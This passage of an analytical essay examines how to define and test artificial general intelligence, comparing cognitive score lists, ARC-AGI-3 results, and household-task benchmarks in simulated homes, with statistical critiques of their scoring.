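| Long-term memory retrieval | List as many uses of a pencil as possible | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Choose the path a zip must follow to close a suitcase | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Tell whether two invented words rhyme | 0% | 6% |
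| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Some of these tasks would be useful preparation for working in a kitchen, but they count for little of the total score. Visual reasoning, which includes the zip, is worth 2 per cent, and GPT-5 scored zero on it. Planning is worth 1 per cent, so a system that could do neither could still score 97 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, since a system with 90 per cent and no long-term memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to averaging the scores, because exceptional strength in one domain can then hide a complete lack of ability in another.

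The psychological theory does not draw the line between mind and body. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from a standard account of the theory, including smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement, motor ability and motor speed. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped all five but kept vision and hearing, which also depend on sensors. They also count how fast a system can move a mouse pointer. In effect, they kept the senses and movements that a person uses at a computer and left out others needed for physical tasks such as cooking.

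The weights matter as much as the list. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same theory but gives sensory and motor ability half of its generality score:

*G* = 0.5 × (mean cognitive score) + 0.5 × (sensorimotor score)

Each domain gets a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. A system with perfect cognitive scores and a sensorimotor score of zero would get 0.5 on this measure, while Hendrycks and colleagues could give it 100 per cent. No experiment can show which weighting is right, because each depends on a decision about what "intelligence" should cover.

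Hendrycks and colleagues account for physical work with a separate term, Replacement AI, for a system that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, including physical ones. Having two terms avoids a dispute over definitions as long as nobody switches between them in the middle of an argument. A company could achieve AGI in their sense without having a system that could replace people who wash dishes for a living.

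### A test modelled on remote work

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2026) proposes the Turing-AGI Test, a practical examination for machines without bodies. The subject, either a machine or a skilled professional, gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software such as a browser and Zoom. Ng compares the machine's situation to that of a remote worker with no webcam. A judge designs several days of work for the subject. For instance, the judge might train the subject as a call-centre operator and then have it take calls, with ongoing feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

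In Ng's test, the judge keeps the work secret until the test begins. The AI therefore faces an unforeseen combination of problems, which is the main argument for testing with household tasks, but it doesn't need a body. The test resembles Nilsson's employment test without physical jobs such as dishwasher and roofer's helper. In a single week, a demanding judge could require language, planning, memory, learning on the job and tact with an angry customer.

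The pass mark is less convincing, because a machine that satisfies one judge has done one job. A claim of generality would need many judges with very different ideas. A remote worker may also never have to tell whether a pan will fit in a cupboard. Ng considers it reasonable to define AGI as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, but people disagree about whether telling if a pan will fit is an intellectual task.

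### Intelligence as efficient learning

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues measure how many domains a system covers, and do not require it to cope with new conditions. That ability is central for Chollet, whose *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. By this definition, if two systems start with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice at tasks they did not know about in advance, the more intelligent one ends up more skilled.

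The full definition takes account of three quantities:

- Priors are the relevant knowledge that the system has before it starts on a task, including whatever its developers built in.
- Experience is the information it picks up in practice, counting only what is relevant to the task and new to the system.
- Generalisation difficulty is how far the behaviour that succeeds in the test differs from the simplest behaviour that would have succeeded in practice.

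Chollet expresses these through algorithmic complexity. The complexity *H*(*s*) of a program *s* is the length of the shortest program that produces it. *H*(*s* | *r*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *s* when it already has *r* to work from. Let *S* be the shortest program that does well enough in the test, *P* the shortest program that would have done best in practice, and *I* the system before practice. Then:

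generalisation difficulty = *H*(*S* | *P*) / *H*(*S*)

priors = [*H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *I*)] / *H*(*S*)

Generalisation difficulty and priors both lie between 0 and 1. Suppose that *S*, a program for setting tables in the test homes, has a complexity of 1,000. If the robot practised in homes just like these, its practice program already works and the generalisation difficulty is close to zero. If the test homes differ so much that the practice program needs another 400 units of instructions, the difficulty is 0.4. If the makers built in enough knowledge of tables that only 300 units were missing before practice began, the priors are 0.7. Nobody can compute *H* exactly for such programs, so the formulas are more useful for designing tests than for producing figures.

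High skill is therefore poor evidence of intelligence when practice is plentiful. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations with the right responses, then handles each new situation by using the response to the most similar stored one. The program hardly generalises, but with unlimited practice data it could master any video game, because some stored situation would always be close enough. A household robot could become skilled in the same way if it practised in a simulator that generates millions of kitchens.

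His real-life example is OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2. It practised for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top human players. Within days of its public release, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably.

Chollet concludes that "there is no task X such that skill at X demonstrates intelligence", unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of new tasks. Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have learned it using abilities that are useful for many other things. A machine may have become good at chess without those abilities.

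This objection applies to some physical tests more than others. It invalidates a fixed chore in a familiar kitchen as a test of general intelligence. It also weakens the Tong Test, despite the endless supply of scenes, because developers who obtain the software that generates them can produce as much practice material as they like. The coffee test in a stranger's home is less vulnerable. Chollet classes a robot that could pass it as capable of broad generalisation, meaning that it can handle unforeseen situations within one wide area of activity, as a fully self-driving car would. He reserves the term general intelligence for extreme generalisation, the ability to handle entirely new kinds of task. On his scale, a robot could pass the coffee test and still fall well short of AGI.

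Chollet's definition of intelligence allows for a body. Its "situations" and "responses" can be a robot's sensor readings and motor movements, so a tester could measure how many attempts a robot needs to learn an unfamiliar chore. But a fair comparison with people would be hard, because Chollet wants tests to assume only the knowledge that humans are born with, which he takes to cover objects, agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. Kitchen chores often depend on knowledge that people had to learn, such as what a colander is for.

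The same principle is a reason to discount much of the score that Hendrycks and colleagues calculate for GPT-5. Chollet would leave reading and writing out of a test of generality because they are products of earlier learning. That objection also applies to general knowledge and much of mathematics. Reading and writing, general knowledge, and mathematics together account for 29 of GPT-5's 57 points.

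Chollet presents his definition as useful, not as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written partly as a dialogue, questions whether everything people mean by intelligence comes down to efficient learning, though it accepts such learning as one manifestation of it. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further, telling Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because abilities can work against one another. Young children learn quickly and flexibly but plan badly. A measure based on efficient learning might rank a small child above her parents, even though only the parents can run a household.

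### ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI series is a set of tests based on Chollet's ideas. Its third version, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan how to reach it. The games assume only the basic inborn knowledge that Chollet describes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the organisation tested about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles, and that humans can solve every game.

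| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Leading models at launch | under 1% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

The launch figure comes from the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's scores for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026) and gives the score for Anthropic's model in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). The rise was uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous model, and 30.2 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

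In the standard setup, a model carries only the notes it chooses to keep from one request to the next. The adapted setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. OpenAI says its changes to the settings do not specifically target this test.

On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with its reasoning effort set to "none", while on the standard setup it scored only 62.7 per cent at maximum effort, so more reasoning cannot explain the difference. The standard score therefore depends heavily on how well a model takes notes, which also matters when a model controls a robot. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test a whole system, including its built-in tools, but they admit that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it, as if a calculator made its owner more intelligent. ARC Prize reports both scores and believes that a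 future AGI should be able to solve the games on the standard setup.

The testers were more surprised by how few moves GPT-6 Astra needed than by its scores. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected models to need more moves than people even when the models succeeded. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline for each level is the median number of moves among players who completed it, so the model was compared only with people who succeeded.

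These results weaken the claim that such tests separate narrow AI from general AI. If the claim were right and the adapted setup were fair, AI would have become general by September 2026, and ARC Prize should have called GPT-6 Astra an AGI, which it declined to do. It had said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, unlike the real world. A low score can still reveal something that ordinary people can do and a model cannot, but a high score shows only that the model has overcome that weakness.

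Chollet's own definition gives another reason for caution, because counting moves measures only the experience a player gathers during a game. The score doesn't account for what the player learned in training, which for a language model is an enormous amount. Even so, GPT-6 Astra learned the rules of games that came without instructions, and it needed fewer moves than people, so arguments from March that models could not do this no longer hold.

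Supporters of household tests can point out that ARC Prize's reservations about its own games resemble the ones they have long had about tests on a screen. But if scores on a test of learning could rise from under 1 per cent to nearly perfect in six months, low scores in a simulated kitchen may not last long either.

### The argument from disability

A woman paralysed from the neck down by an injury cannot set a table, but she is as intelligent as she was before. Being able to set a table is therefore not necessary for general intelligence. This argument supplies the justification for leaving out physical tasks that "Levels of AGI" lacks. If physical tasks counted, Morris and colleagues' method of ruling systems out would also rule her out.

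The argument shows that general intelligence doesn't require strength, balance or dexterity, but it doesn't show the same for perception, spatial reasoning or planning. The paralysed woman can't move her muscles, but she can see the cups, remember how many guests are coming and tell a helper to move a glass away from the edge. Burnell and colleagues make a similar distinction between carrying out an action and deciding which action to attempt. A model that only has to tell a working robot to "pick up the cup" is in much the same position as the woman with her helper, so if it fails to set the table, physical inability doesn't explain the failure.

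Her case also does not show whether a mind needs a body to develop, because she had spent years reaching for things and carrying them before the injury. Someone unable to move since birth would be a stronger example, but that person would still have lived in real rooms, among objects and people, with the senses to learn from them.

Defenders of the household test can accept all this and reply that the test is about what should convince us that a machine is intelligent, which is the question Tan and Jaiswal ask. We don't need to see the paralysed woman set a table to know that she is intelligent, because she talks, remembers and learns, and we know from experience with other people which abilities usually accompany these. That experience is a poor guide to machines. In October 2025, GPT-5 had full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories, a combination that would be extraordinary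 in a healthy adult.

The reply explains why a conversation may be enough to judge a person but not a machine. But it leaves open the possibility that a system that cannot set a table is still an AGI, and it does not show that the additional evidence must be physical. Several weeks of varied, undisclosed work under judges like Ng's would also make it hard to believe that a model had only learned separate tricks.

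Physical tasks are still useful for testing abilities that desk work seldom requires, such as keeping track of where things are or noticing that a cup has slipped. Their value as evidence about general intelligence depends on how often models that do well at desk work do badly at physical tasks, which experiments can measure.

### The questions of fact

Part of the dispute is about the meaning of a word, and no result will settle it. But the two sides also disagree, or at least place their bets differently, on questions that evidence can answer:

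1. Do general-purpose models fail at household tasks that people find easy, even when other software takes care of the movements?
2. Is a task that combines several abilities harder than a model's scores on the separate abilities would suggest? If it is not, a list of separate scores like that of Hendrycks and colleagues may be all that testers need.
3. When a model fails in a body, how much of the failure comes from the model, and how much from the cameras, commands and delays that connect it to the robot? The cognitive view is easier to defend if the connection is mostly to blame.
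4. Can a model that learned mainly from text and images control a robot without long practice, and do models that improve at tests like ARC-AGI-3 also improve in real rooms? If so, a test without a body may reveal most of what a household test would.
5. Can a specialised robot learn to pass household tests through practice alone, including tests with unfamiliar homes, objects and requests? If it can, passing is not sufficient for general intelligence.
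6. How long after matching people at cognitive work will machines match them at physical work? If the gap is short, forecasts of AGI will depend little on which definition the forecaster uses.

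## The 2025 home test of seventeen models

The study that supplied the table-setting example is the most direct evidence on whether general-purpose models fail at easy household jobs. Zhang and colleagues published it in September 2025 and revised it that November. They tested seventeen multimodal models on eight kinds of job in a simulated home. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, averaging 24.53 points out of 100, and OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 21.54. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models are still far from what general intelligence requires. It is hard to dispute that the tested models fall short, but how far short depends heavily on the design and marking of the tasks.

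### The home and its rules

The simulated home runs on Unreal Engine 5, software made for video games. *TongSIM* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulator, which comes from the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI). The simulator has 115 indoor scenes, from modern flats to a medieval castle, with thousands of objects and 28 ways of interacting with them.

At every step, the agent gets a strip of three camera pictures, with the side views pointing 45 degrees to the left and right. The strip comes with a text file that lists each object's identifier, name and position. Zhang and colleagues tell the model that it is "a young girl" in this home and must keep acting until the job is done.

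The model moves the girl's body by choosing commands from a menu. Some commands are simple, such as stepping forward or picking up a named object. Others combine several movements, such as walking to a cup and picking it up. The menu lists what information each command needs, when it can be used and what it changes.

Zhang and colleagues did not retrain any model or allow the extra software that developers often add, including separate memory systems, database searches and outside tools. They wanted to measure the models themselves, and they accept that these restrictions may have kept the models from performing their best. Such restrictions can lower scores a lot, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the ARC-AGI-3 games show, although that was a newer model on a different kind of test.

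### The eight tasks

The tasks come from things that children learn to do between birth and the age of six.

| Task | What the agent has to do | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | Walk round a room and count, for example, the objects of one colour or the people doing a certain thing | Correct answers |
| Selecting gifts | Choose a present from a set, for example for a sick friend or for Mother's Day | Correct answers |
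| Building blocks | Build a shape from small cubes, following a description or pictures | Similarity to the target shape |
| Jigsaw | Arrange square blocks so that they copy a picture | Each block in its correct place |
| Understanding buttons | Press buttons and say what they do to doors, fans or lights | Correct answers |
| Setting tables | Put a cluttered dining table, desk or tea table in order | A rating of how sensible and neat the result is |
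| Tidying rooms | Put things away in a bedroom, kitchen, living room or study | The share of items put away correctly |
| Preparing baggage | Find and pack suitable things for a trip, such as a summer camp or a picnic | Points for each item, scaled to a maximum of 100 |

Two of the six versions of the tidying task come without instructions, so the agent has to notice for itself that something needs doing. These versions come closest to the Tong Test's requirement that an AGI set its own tasks.

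Counting and gift selection differ from the other tasks in what the model receives. The general description of the experiment includes the object list in every observation, but the descriptions of these two tasks mention only the instruction and the pictures. Leaving out the list would make sense for counting, because a model could use it to count the red objects without looking at the room. Both tasks also end with an answer in words and don't require the agent to move an object. The buttons task ends with words too, but the agent has to press the buttons first.

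### The scores

The table shows the scores of GPT-5, which led overall, and of the best open model (one that anyone can download), along with the highest score that any of the seventeen models reached on each task.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Llama-4-Maverick | Highest of the 17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting objects | 48.00 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 54.00 (o3) |
| Selecting gifts | 68.06 | 69.06 | 50.30 | 69.06 (GPT-5) |
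| Building blocks | 10.00 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 12.50 (Doubao-1.5-vision-pro) |
| Jigsaw | 5.05 | 6.03 | 6.58 | 8.00 (Grok 3) |
| Understanding buttons | 3.33 | 3.33 | 0.00 | 5.00 (Doubao-1.5-vision-pro) |
| Setting tables | 26.68 | 28.68 | 15.75 | 28.68 (GPT-5) |
| Tidying rooms | 22.77 | 16.00 | 0.42 | 23.22 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Preparing baggage | 12.38 | 9.50 | 3.00 | 12.38 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| **Mean** | **24.53** | **21.54** | **14.48** | |

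The weakness is common to all of the models. Even an imaginary model with the highest score in every row would average only 26.6.

Most of the points come from counting and gifts, the two tasks in which the agent has nothing to move. They account for 116.06 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 196.27 points across all eight tasks, or 59 per cent, and its mean score on the other six is 13.4. For GPT-5, the two tasks account for 61 per cent of the points, and the mean of the rest is 11.2. These six-task means, about half the headline scores, are therefore a better guide to how well the models could act in a home.

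Leaving out the two tasks also changes the comparison between models. Zhang and colleagues describe the gap between proprietary and open models as not substantial. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 1.7 times as high as Llama-4-Maverick over all eight tasks, but 2.7 times as high over the other six. Llama-4-Maverick succeeded at choosing a gift about half the time but put away almost no objects.

The order of the leading models is much less certain than their general weakness. Every counting score is an even number, which is what fifty questions marked right or wrong would produce. If there were fifty, the standard error for a model that answers about half of them correctly is:

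√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) ≈ 0.07

That is 7 points, so the 6-point gap between o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could easily be luck. The button scores are all multiples of 1.67, which suggests that there were sixty questions and the best model answered three correctly. The results table has no margins of error, and the top four models overall are within three points of each other.

The paper also gives two conflicting sets of scores for o3, both very low. One passage reports 17.38 on the jigsaw and 8.33 on the buttons, while the results table lists 6.40 and 3.33. Sun and colleagues reprint the table's figures, so the group probably stands by those.

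### What would random placement earn?

The jigsaw scores hardly vary, running from 4.50 to 8.00, and models that do well overall do no better on the jigsaw than those that do poorly. The five models with the highest overall means average 5.8 on the jigsaw, while the five with the lowest average 6.4. Qwen-VL-plus ranks second to last overall but second on the jigsaw.

Such a pattern would be expected if every model were placing the blocks more or less at random. Suppose that a puzzle has *n* blocks and *n* places. A block put down at random has a 1/*n* chance of landing in its own place. The expected number of correct blocks is then:

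*n* × (1/*n*) = 1

This is true however many blocks there are, so the expected score is 100/*n*. Chance alone would give an average of 11.1 points with nine blocks, 6.25 with sixteen and 4 with twenty-five. Zhang and colleagues do not state how many blocks they used. The seventeen models' average jigsaw score is 6.3, almost exactly what chance would give with sixteen blocks.

The match could be a coincidence. Some agents may have left blocks where they were or run out of time, and the four types of puzzle may have had different numbers of blocks. But without a score for random placement, nobody can tell whether 8 points show a little skill or none. Testers usually correct for luck with a formula of this kind, in which *c* is the score expected by chance:

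corrected score = 100 × (score − *c*) / (100 − *c*)

With sixteen blocks, Grok 3's 8.00 becomes 1.9, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 5.05 falls slightly below zero. The jigsaw would then give no information about which model has better spatial reasoning, but it would still show that none of them could do the puzzle using these commands.

Other tasks need a similar check. A model that picks one of four gifts at random would be right a quarter of the time, so how good GPT-5's 69 is depends on how many gifts were on offer and whether second-best choices earned points. They probably did, because right-or-wrong marks on a few dozen questions would give rounder numbers than scores such as 68.06. An agent that leaves a cluttered table alone might also earn some points for items already in a sensible place. Scores for an agent that acts at random and one that does nothing would have settled both questions with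 little extra work.

### How much of the job is left for the model

The study is meant to test perception, reasoning and movement together, but the simulator handles much of the perception and most of the movement. In the worked example, the identifiers for the table and cup contain the words "DiningTable" and "Cup_Mug". A model that reads them can identify and locate the objects even if it cannot interpret the pictures.

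The simulator can also help with spatial precision, which a child setting a table has to manage on her own. Sun and colleagues describe marked points on objects that guide the hand to a handle or a button, and "placement points" that line objects up automatically, for example a cup under the tap of a water dispenser.

This weakens the test as a measure of composite ability, but it makes some of the failures more informative. In the tidying task, the best model put away fewer than a quarter of the items correctly. The simulator gave so much help that poor vision and clumsy manipulation are unlikely to be the main reasons. The remaining explanations are mostly weaknesses in abilities that supporters of a purely cognitive definition of AGI would also count, such as knowing where a book belongs and remembering which items are still on the floor. The jigsaw, by contrast, requires good vision,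 because a list of names and colours does not show which part of a picture is on which block. A low score there could come from poor vision, poor reasoning or both.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on surface-level correlations between words, images and movements and lack a real grasp of objects, space and social life. The scores are consistent with that explanation but do not favor it over more mundane ones. A model may have written commands that the simulator could not execute. If the clock ran while models composed their answers, slow and careful models would have had less time to act than faster ones. An analysis of failed attempts could show how often these problems occurred.

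The marking also adds some uncertainty. Either human experts or an automatic system marked block building and table setting, and Zhang and colleagues don't give separate scores for the two kinds of judge or report how closely the two agreed. The models did better at table setting than at any other task that requires moving things, so the most encouraging result for physical work depends on a judgement of neatness.

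Zhang and colleagues admit that they did not match the difficulty of the tasks. They rank object understanding as the models' relative strength and the spatial tasks as especially hard, but the difference between 48 for counting and 10 for building blocks means little on its own, because the counting questions may have been easier. Checking this would require giving the same tasks to people.

### Children on the same tasks

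Zhang and colleagues tested only models, but the group tested people on other tasks in the same simulator. Sun and colleagues had people search a home for paper balls. They succeeded every time, against 60 per cent for a program trained for the task. A person steering a simulated robot dog through a crowd scored 92.7, against 43.1 for the better of two conventional planning systems. Neither result shows how well people would do on the eight household tasks.

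Two Chinese documents from 2026 compare models with children on a set of eight similar tasks. *人类智能启发的通用人工智能发展阶段测试* (彭, 何 and colleagues, 2026), a paper on testing the developmental stages of AGI, aimed the tasks at the abilities of five- and six-year-olds. People could enter the simulated home using virtual-reality equipment that tracked their movements. The paper covers four older models (GPT-4o, Claude-3.5, Qwen and Doubao), with ten to fifteen attempts at each task, and reports a significant gap between the models and children.

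Actual figures for children appear in *家庭环境通用人工智能视觉心智能力测试规范*, a standard that Beijing's market regulator issued in May 2026 for testing AGI in the home. BIGAI and Peking University were among the organisations that drafted it. An appendix contains the following example, which includes two unnamed models. The means are not in the standard and have been added here.

| Task | Children | Model 1 | Model 2 |
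|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | 88% | 15% | 16% |
| Understanding buttons | 74% | 40% | 33% |
| Building blocks | 74% | 13% | 20% |
| Sorting and counting objects | 70% | 33% | 27% |
| Tidying a desk or table | 69% | 30% | 13% |
| Selecting gifts | 57% | 29% | 34% |
| Packing a suitcase | 52% | 55% | 5% |
| Cleaning a room | 50% | 24% | 15% |
| **Mean** | **66.8%** | **29.9%** | **20.4%** |

The children did much better than the models overall, but they got only half the available points on room cleaning, and one model beat them at packing. Zhang and colleagues' assumption that people can do these tasks reliably is therefore too strong, at least for children and for this way of scoring. Because the children fell well short of 100, that is also the wrong benchmark for the models. Model 1 scored 30 per cent of the maximum, which is 45 per cent of the children's score.

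The tasks ranked differently in difficulty for the children and the models, which is more interesting than the average scores. The jigsaw was the easiest task for the children and one of the hardest for both models. The children found choosing gifts harder than building with blocks, while the models found it easier. If the models scored low on spatial tasks only because those tasks are harder in general, the children should have struggled with them too. The different order is better evidence of a specific weakness in spatial work than anything in the 2025 scores. But the children may have had an advantage unrelated to intelligence, because turning a block by hand is easier than describing each move in a command.

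The Beijing Municipal Administration for Market Regulation presents the figures only to illustrate how to report results. The appendix omits the children's ages, their number, and how they took the test. The table therefore gives reason to expect a large gap between children and older models, but it does not reliably measure that gap.

The children's scores also can't be compared directly with those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, because the tasks or the marking must have differed. A direct comparison would make eight of the seventeen models of 2025 better than children at choosing gifts. No model in the 2025 study scored more than 5 on the buttons, while the two in the appendix scored 33 and 40. 彭 and colleagues call the buttons one of the simpler tasks, on which their models came close to 30 points. In the 2025 results, GPT-4o scored 3.33 on the buttons and Claude-3.5-Sonnet scored zero.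 A tenfold difference between two versions of a task with the same name is a good reason not to treat any of these scores as a fixed property of a model.

The standard also proposes a different way of combining the scores. It subtracts a penalty for unevenness from the mean:

*T* = *μ* − *λσ*

Here *μ* is the mean accuracy across the types of task, *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much the accuracies vary, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty. With *λ* = 1, Model 1 gets 0.172, Model 2 gets 0.108 and the children get 0.55. The formula would reduce Gemini 2.5 Pro's 2025 score from 0.245 to 0.03, because so many of its points come from two tasks.

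A penalty of this kind makes it harder for a model that lacks an ability to score well by doing better on other tasks. But it works properly only if the tasks are about equally hard, since otherwise a model loses points because of the testers' choice of tasks. The standard's definition of accuracy is also flawed, because it counts irrelevant jobs that the agent rightly ignores as successes. If half the jobs in a trial were irrelevant, an agent that never moved would score 50 per cent.

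### No newer models on the leaderboard

BIGAI publishes a ranking for the eight tasks. At the end of November 2026, its *Artificial General Intelligence Evaluation System* still listed Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the top five, with the same scores as in the 2025 study. BIGAI's *General Testing* advertises direct comparisons between AI agents and children on the same tasks, but the ranking has no row for children. The group's other ranking, for generated tasks in unfamiliar homes, does include a human baseline.

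BIGAI misleadingly describes the leaderboard scores as measuring "how often" each model completes the tasks. Most of the eight tasks give partial credit or a rating, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's 26.7 for setting tables does not mean that it properly set about one table in four.

Neither the ranking nor the later papers include a score for GPT-6 Astra or any other model released in 2026. The low scores are for models from 2024 and 2025, so they cannot show how current models would do in the same home. A rerun would be informative only if it used the 2025 version of the tasks and retested some of the old models, because the button scores show how much a new version of the tasks can change the result.

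## Is combining abilities harder than using each one separately?

A model may score low on household jobs because it can't combine the abilities they require, even though it has each one. Supporters of composite tasks believe separate tests miss this weakness. Alternatively, the model may make occasional mistakes at any step, so it rarely finishes a long job without one. In that case, researchers can predict its score on the whole job from its reliability at each step, and composite tasks add little to separate tests.

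### How small errors multiply

Suppose that setting a table takes twelve steps, that a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and that one failed step spoils the job. The probability of success is then:

P(whole job) = *p*¹²

A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time sets the table properly 54 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 89 per cent of the time. At the lower rate, the model would therefore fail to set the table properly in almost half its attempts, even if it had no trouble combining abilities.

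Retries change the picture. If the model may try each step a second time, a step fails only when both attempts fail:

1 − (0.05 × 0.05) = 0.9975

0.9975¹² ≈ 0.97

This is a best case because it assumes that the model notices every failure and that no failure does damage that prevents a second attempt, such as breaking a cup. If the model repairs only a share *r* of its mistakes, each step succeeds with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*, and the benefit is smaller.

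Scores on long jobs also exaggerate progress. A model whose success rate per step rises from 86 to 97 per cent goes from completing 16 per cent of twelve-step jobs to 69 per cent. A sudden jump in composite scores therefore may not mean the model has gained a new ability.

### The product test

The two explanations make different predictions. Let *A* be finding the cup and *B* placing it correctly. By the rules of probability:

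P(*A* and *B*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* | *A*)

The last term is the chance of placing the cup, given that the model has found it. If having to search makes no difference to the placing, this equals P(*B*), and the combined success rate is simply the product of the separate rates. Dividing one by the other gives a measure of coordination:

*C* = P(*A* and *B*) / [P(*A*) × P(*B*)]

A model that finds 80 per cent of cups and places 70 per cent correctly in separate tests should do both 56 per cent of the time. If it manages only 30 per cent, *C* is about 0.54 (30/56), which suggests that combining the two abilities adds difficulty. Perhaps the model fails to retain the plate's location while it looks for the cup.

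The test relies on success at one part being independent of success at the other, but the two can be positively or negatively correlated. For example, a model might succeed at each part 90 per cent of the time in half the homes, which are easy, and only 10 per cent of the time in the other half, which are dark and cluttered. Each part then has an overall success rate of 50 per cent, and the product is 25 per cent. But the model does both parts 81 per cent of the time in easy homes and 1 per cent in hard ones, or 41 per cent overall. The differences between homes raise *C* to 1.64, enough to hide a real difficulty in coordinating the two parts.

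Other kinds of dependence push *C* down. If the parts share a limit on the number of actions, a long search leaves fewer actions for placing the cup. A clumsy grasp can leave the cup at an awkward angle, which makes the next step harder for any agent, however well it coordinates. The test works only if the separate tasks are as hard as the corresponding parts of the combined one.

### Navigation and interaction in SpatialWorld

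SpatialWorld, which Gao and colleagues published in June 2026, suits the product test because its physical tasks come in three types. Navigation tasks require reaching a place or an object without changing anything. Interaction tasks require changing an object, for example by opening or moving it, without much searching. Hybrid tasks, such as returning a bowl to the kitchen and bringing a pen back to the living room, require both.

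The fifteen models worked from camera images alone and chose high-level commands such as moving, turning or picking something up. Across all 760 tasks, GPT-5 did best with a success rate of 17.4 per cent. Without the abstract computer games, its rate was 14.4 per cent.

| | Navigation | Interaction | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the 15 models | No figure in the text | 50.2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5 | At most 8.6% | 69.4% | 12.1% |
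| Best model | 8.6% (a Gemini model) | 69.4% (GPT-5) | 12.1% (GPT-5) |

Gao and colleagues regard the gap between interaction and hybrid tasks as evidence of a compound bottleneck. However, this compares the hybrid tasks only with the easier of their two ingredients. Navigation alone defeated the models more than nine times out of ten. Since no model exceeded 8.6 per cent on it, the product for GPT-5 is at most:

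0.694 × 0.086 ≈ 0.06

GPT-5 completed 12.1 per cent of hybrid tasks, at least twice the rate the product predicts. Across all fifteen models, the average product is at most 4.3 per cent, and the models completed 4.2 per cent of hybrid tasks on average. At face value, these figures show no added difficulty from combining abilities.

The published scores don't rule out an added difficulty from combining abilities either, because the tasks don't match. The physical set includes 133 tasks in simulated streets and a simulated city, where routes are long, so the navigation score probably understates how well the models can cross a room. The interaction score likely overstates how well they can handle the manipulation in hybrid tasks, which by Gao and colleagues' definition takes several steps, because most of the models' successes were short operations such as turning on a device. The overall scores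 also imply that interaction tasks make up at most about 13 per cent of the physical set, so the 69.4 per cent comes from a small sample. The published figures allow a rough bound, but a proper test would need navigation and interaction tasks taken from the same jobs.

GPT-5.4 solved 40 of the 609 single-agent physical tasks, while the older GPT-5 solved 78. In the settings with comparable logs, GPT-5.4 wrongly declared the task finished in 32.4 per cent of its failures and gave up in another 48.5 per cent. GPT-5 more often kept going until it ran out of steps. When the task was to turn on a laptop and check that it was on, GPT-5.4 stopped after two steps and failed, while GPT-5 took 18 steps and succeeded.

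Knowing when a job is done is a separate ability. A quiz about pictures doesn't measure it, because the tester decides when each question ends. Composite tasks can therefore reveal a weakness that the usual separate tests miss, even if combining abilities adds no difficulty.

### Single abilities in EmbodiedBench and BEAR

In EmbodiedBench (Yang et al., 2025), some short movements were harder for models than long household jobs, which suggests that combining abilities is not the main difficulty. The benchmark has 1,128 tasks in four simulated settings. In two of them, the model does household jobs using ready-made actions such as finding or picking up an object. The other two require low-level control, one for moving around a room in small steps and one for positioning a robot's hand.

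GPT-4o's scores depended less on how many abilities a task combined than on whether the model had to produce precise hand positions. It completed 56.3 and 59.0 per cent of the tasks in the two household settings and 57.7 per cent of the low-level navigation tasks, but only 28.9 per cent of the manipulation tasks, a score no other model beat. The household tasks required more planning, but software handled the exact movements.

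*BEAR* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) splits embodied tasks into fourteen skills and tests them with 4,469 questions that use images or video. To rinse a cup, for example, an agent has to work out the next action, find the tap, plan a path to it, judge its direction, point to its handle and predict how the handle moves. GPT-5 did best of the twenty models, with an average of 52 per cent. Five volunteers, who answered a smaller set of forty questions per skill, averaged 89.4 per cent.

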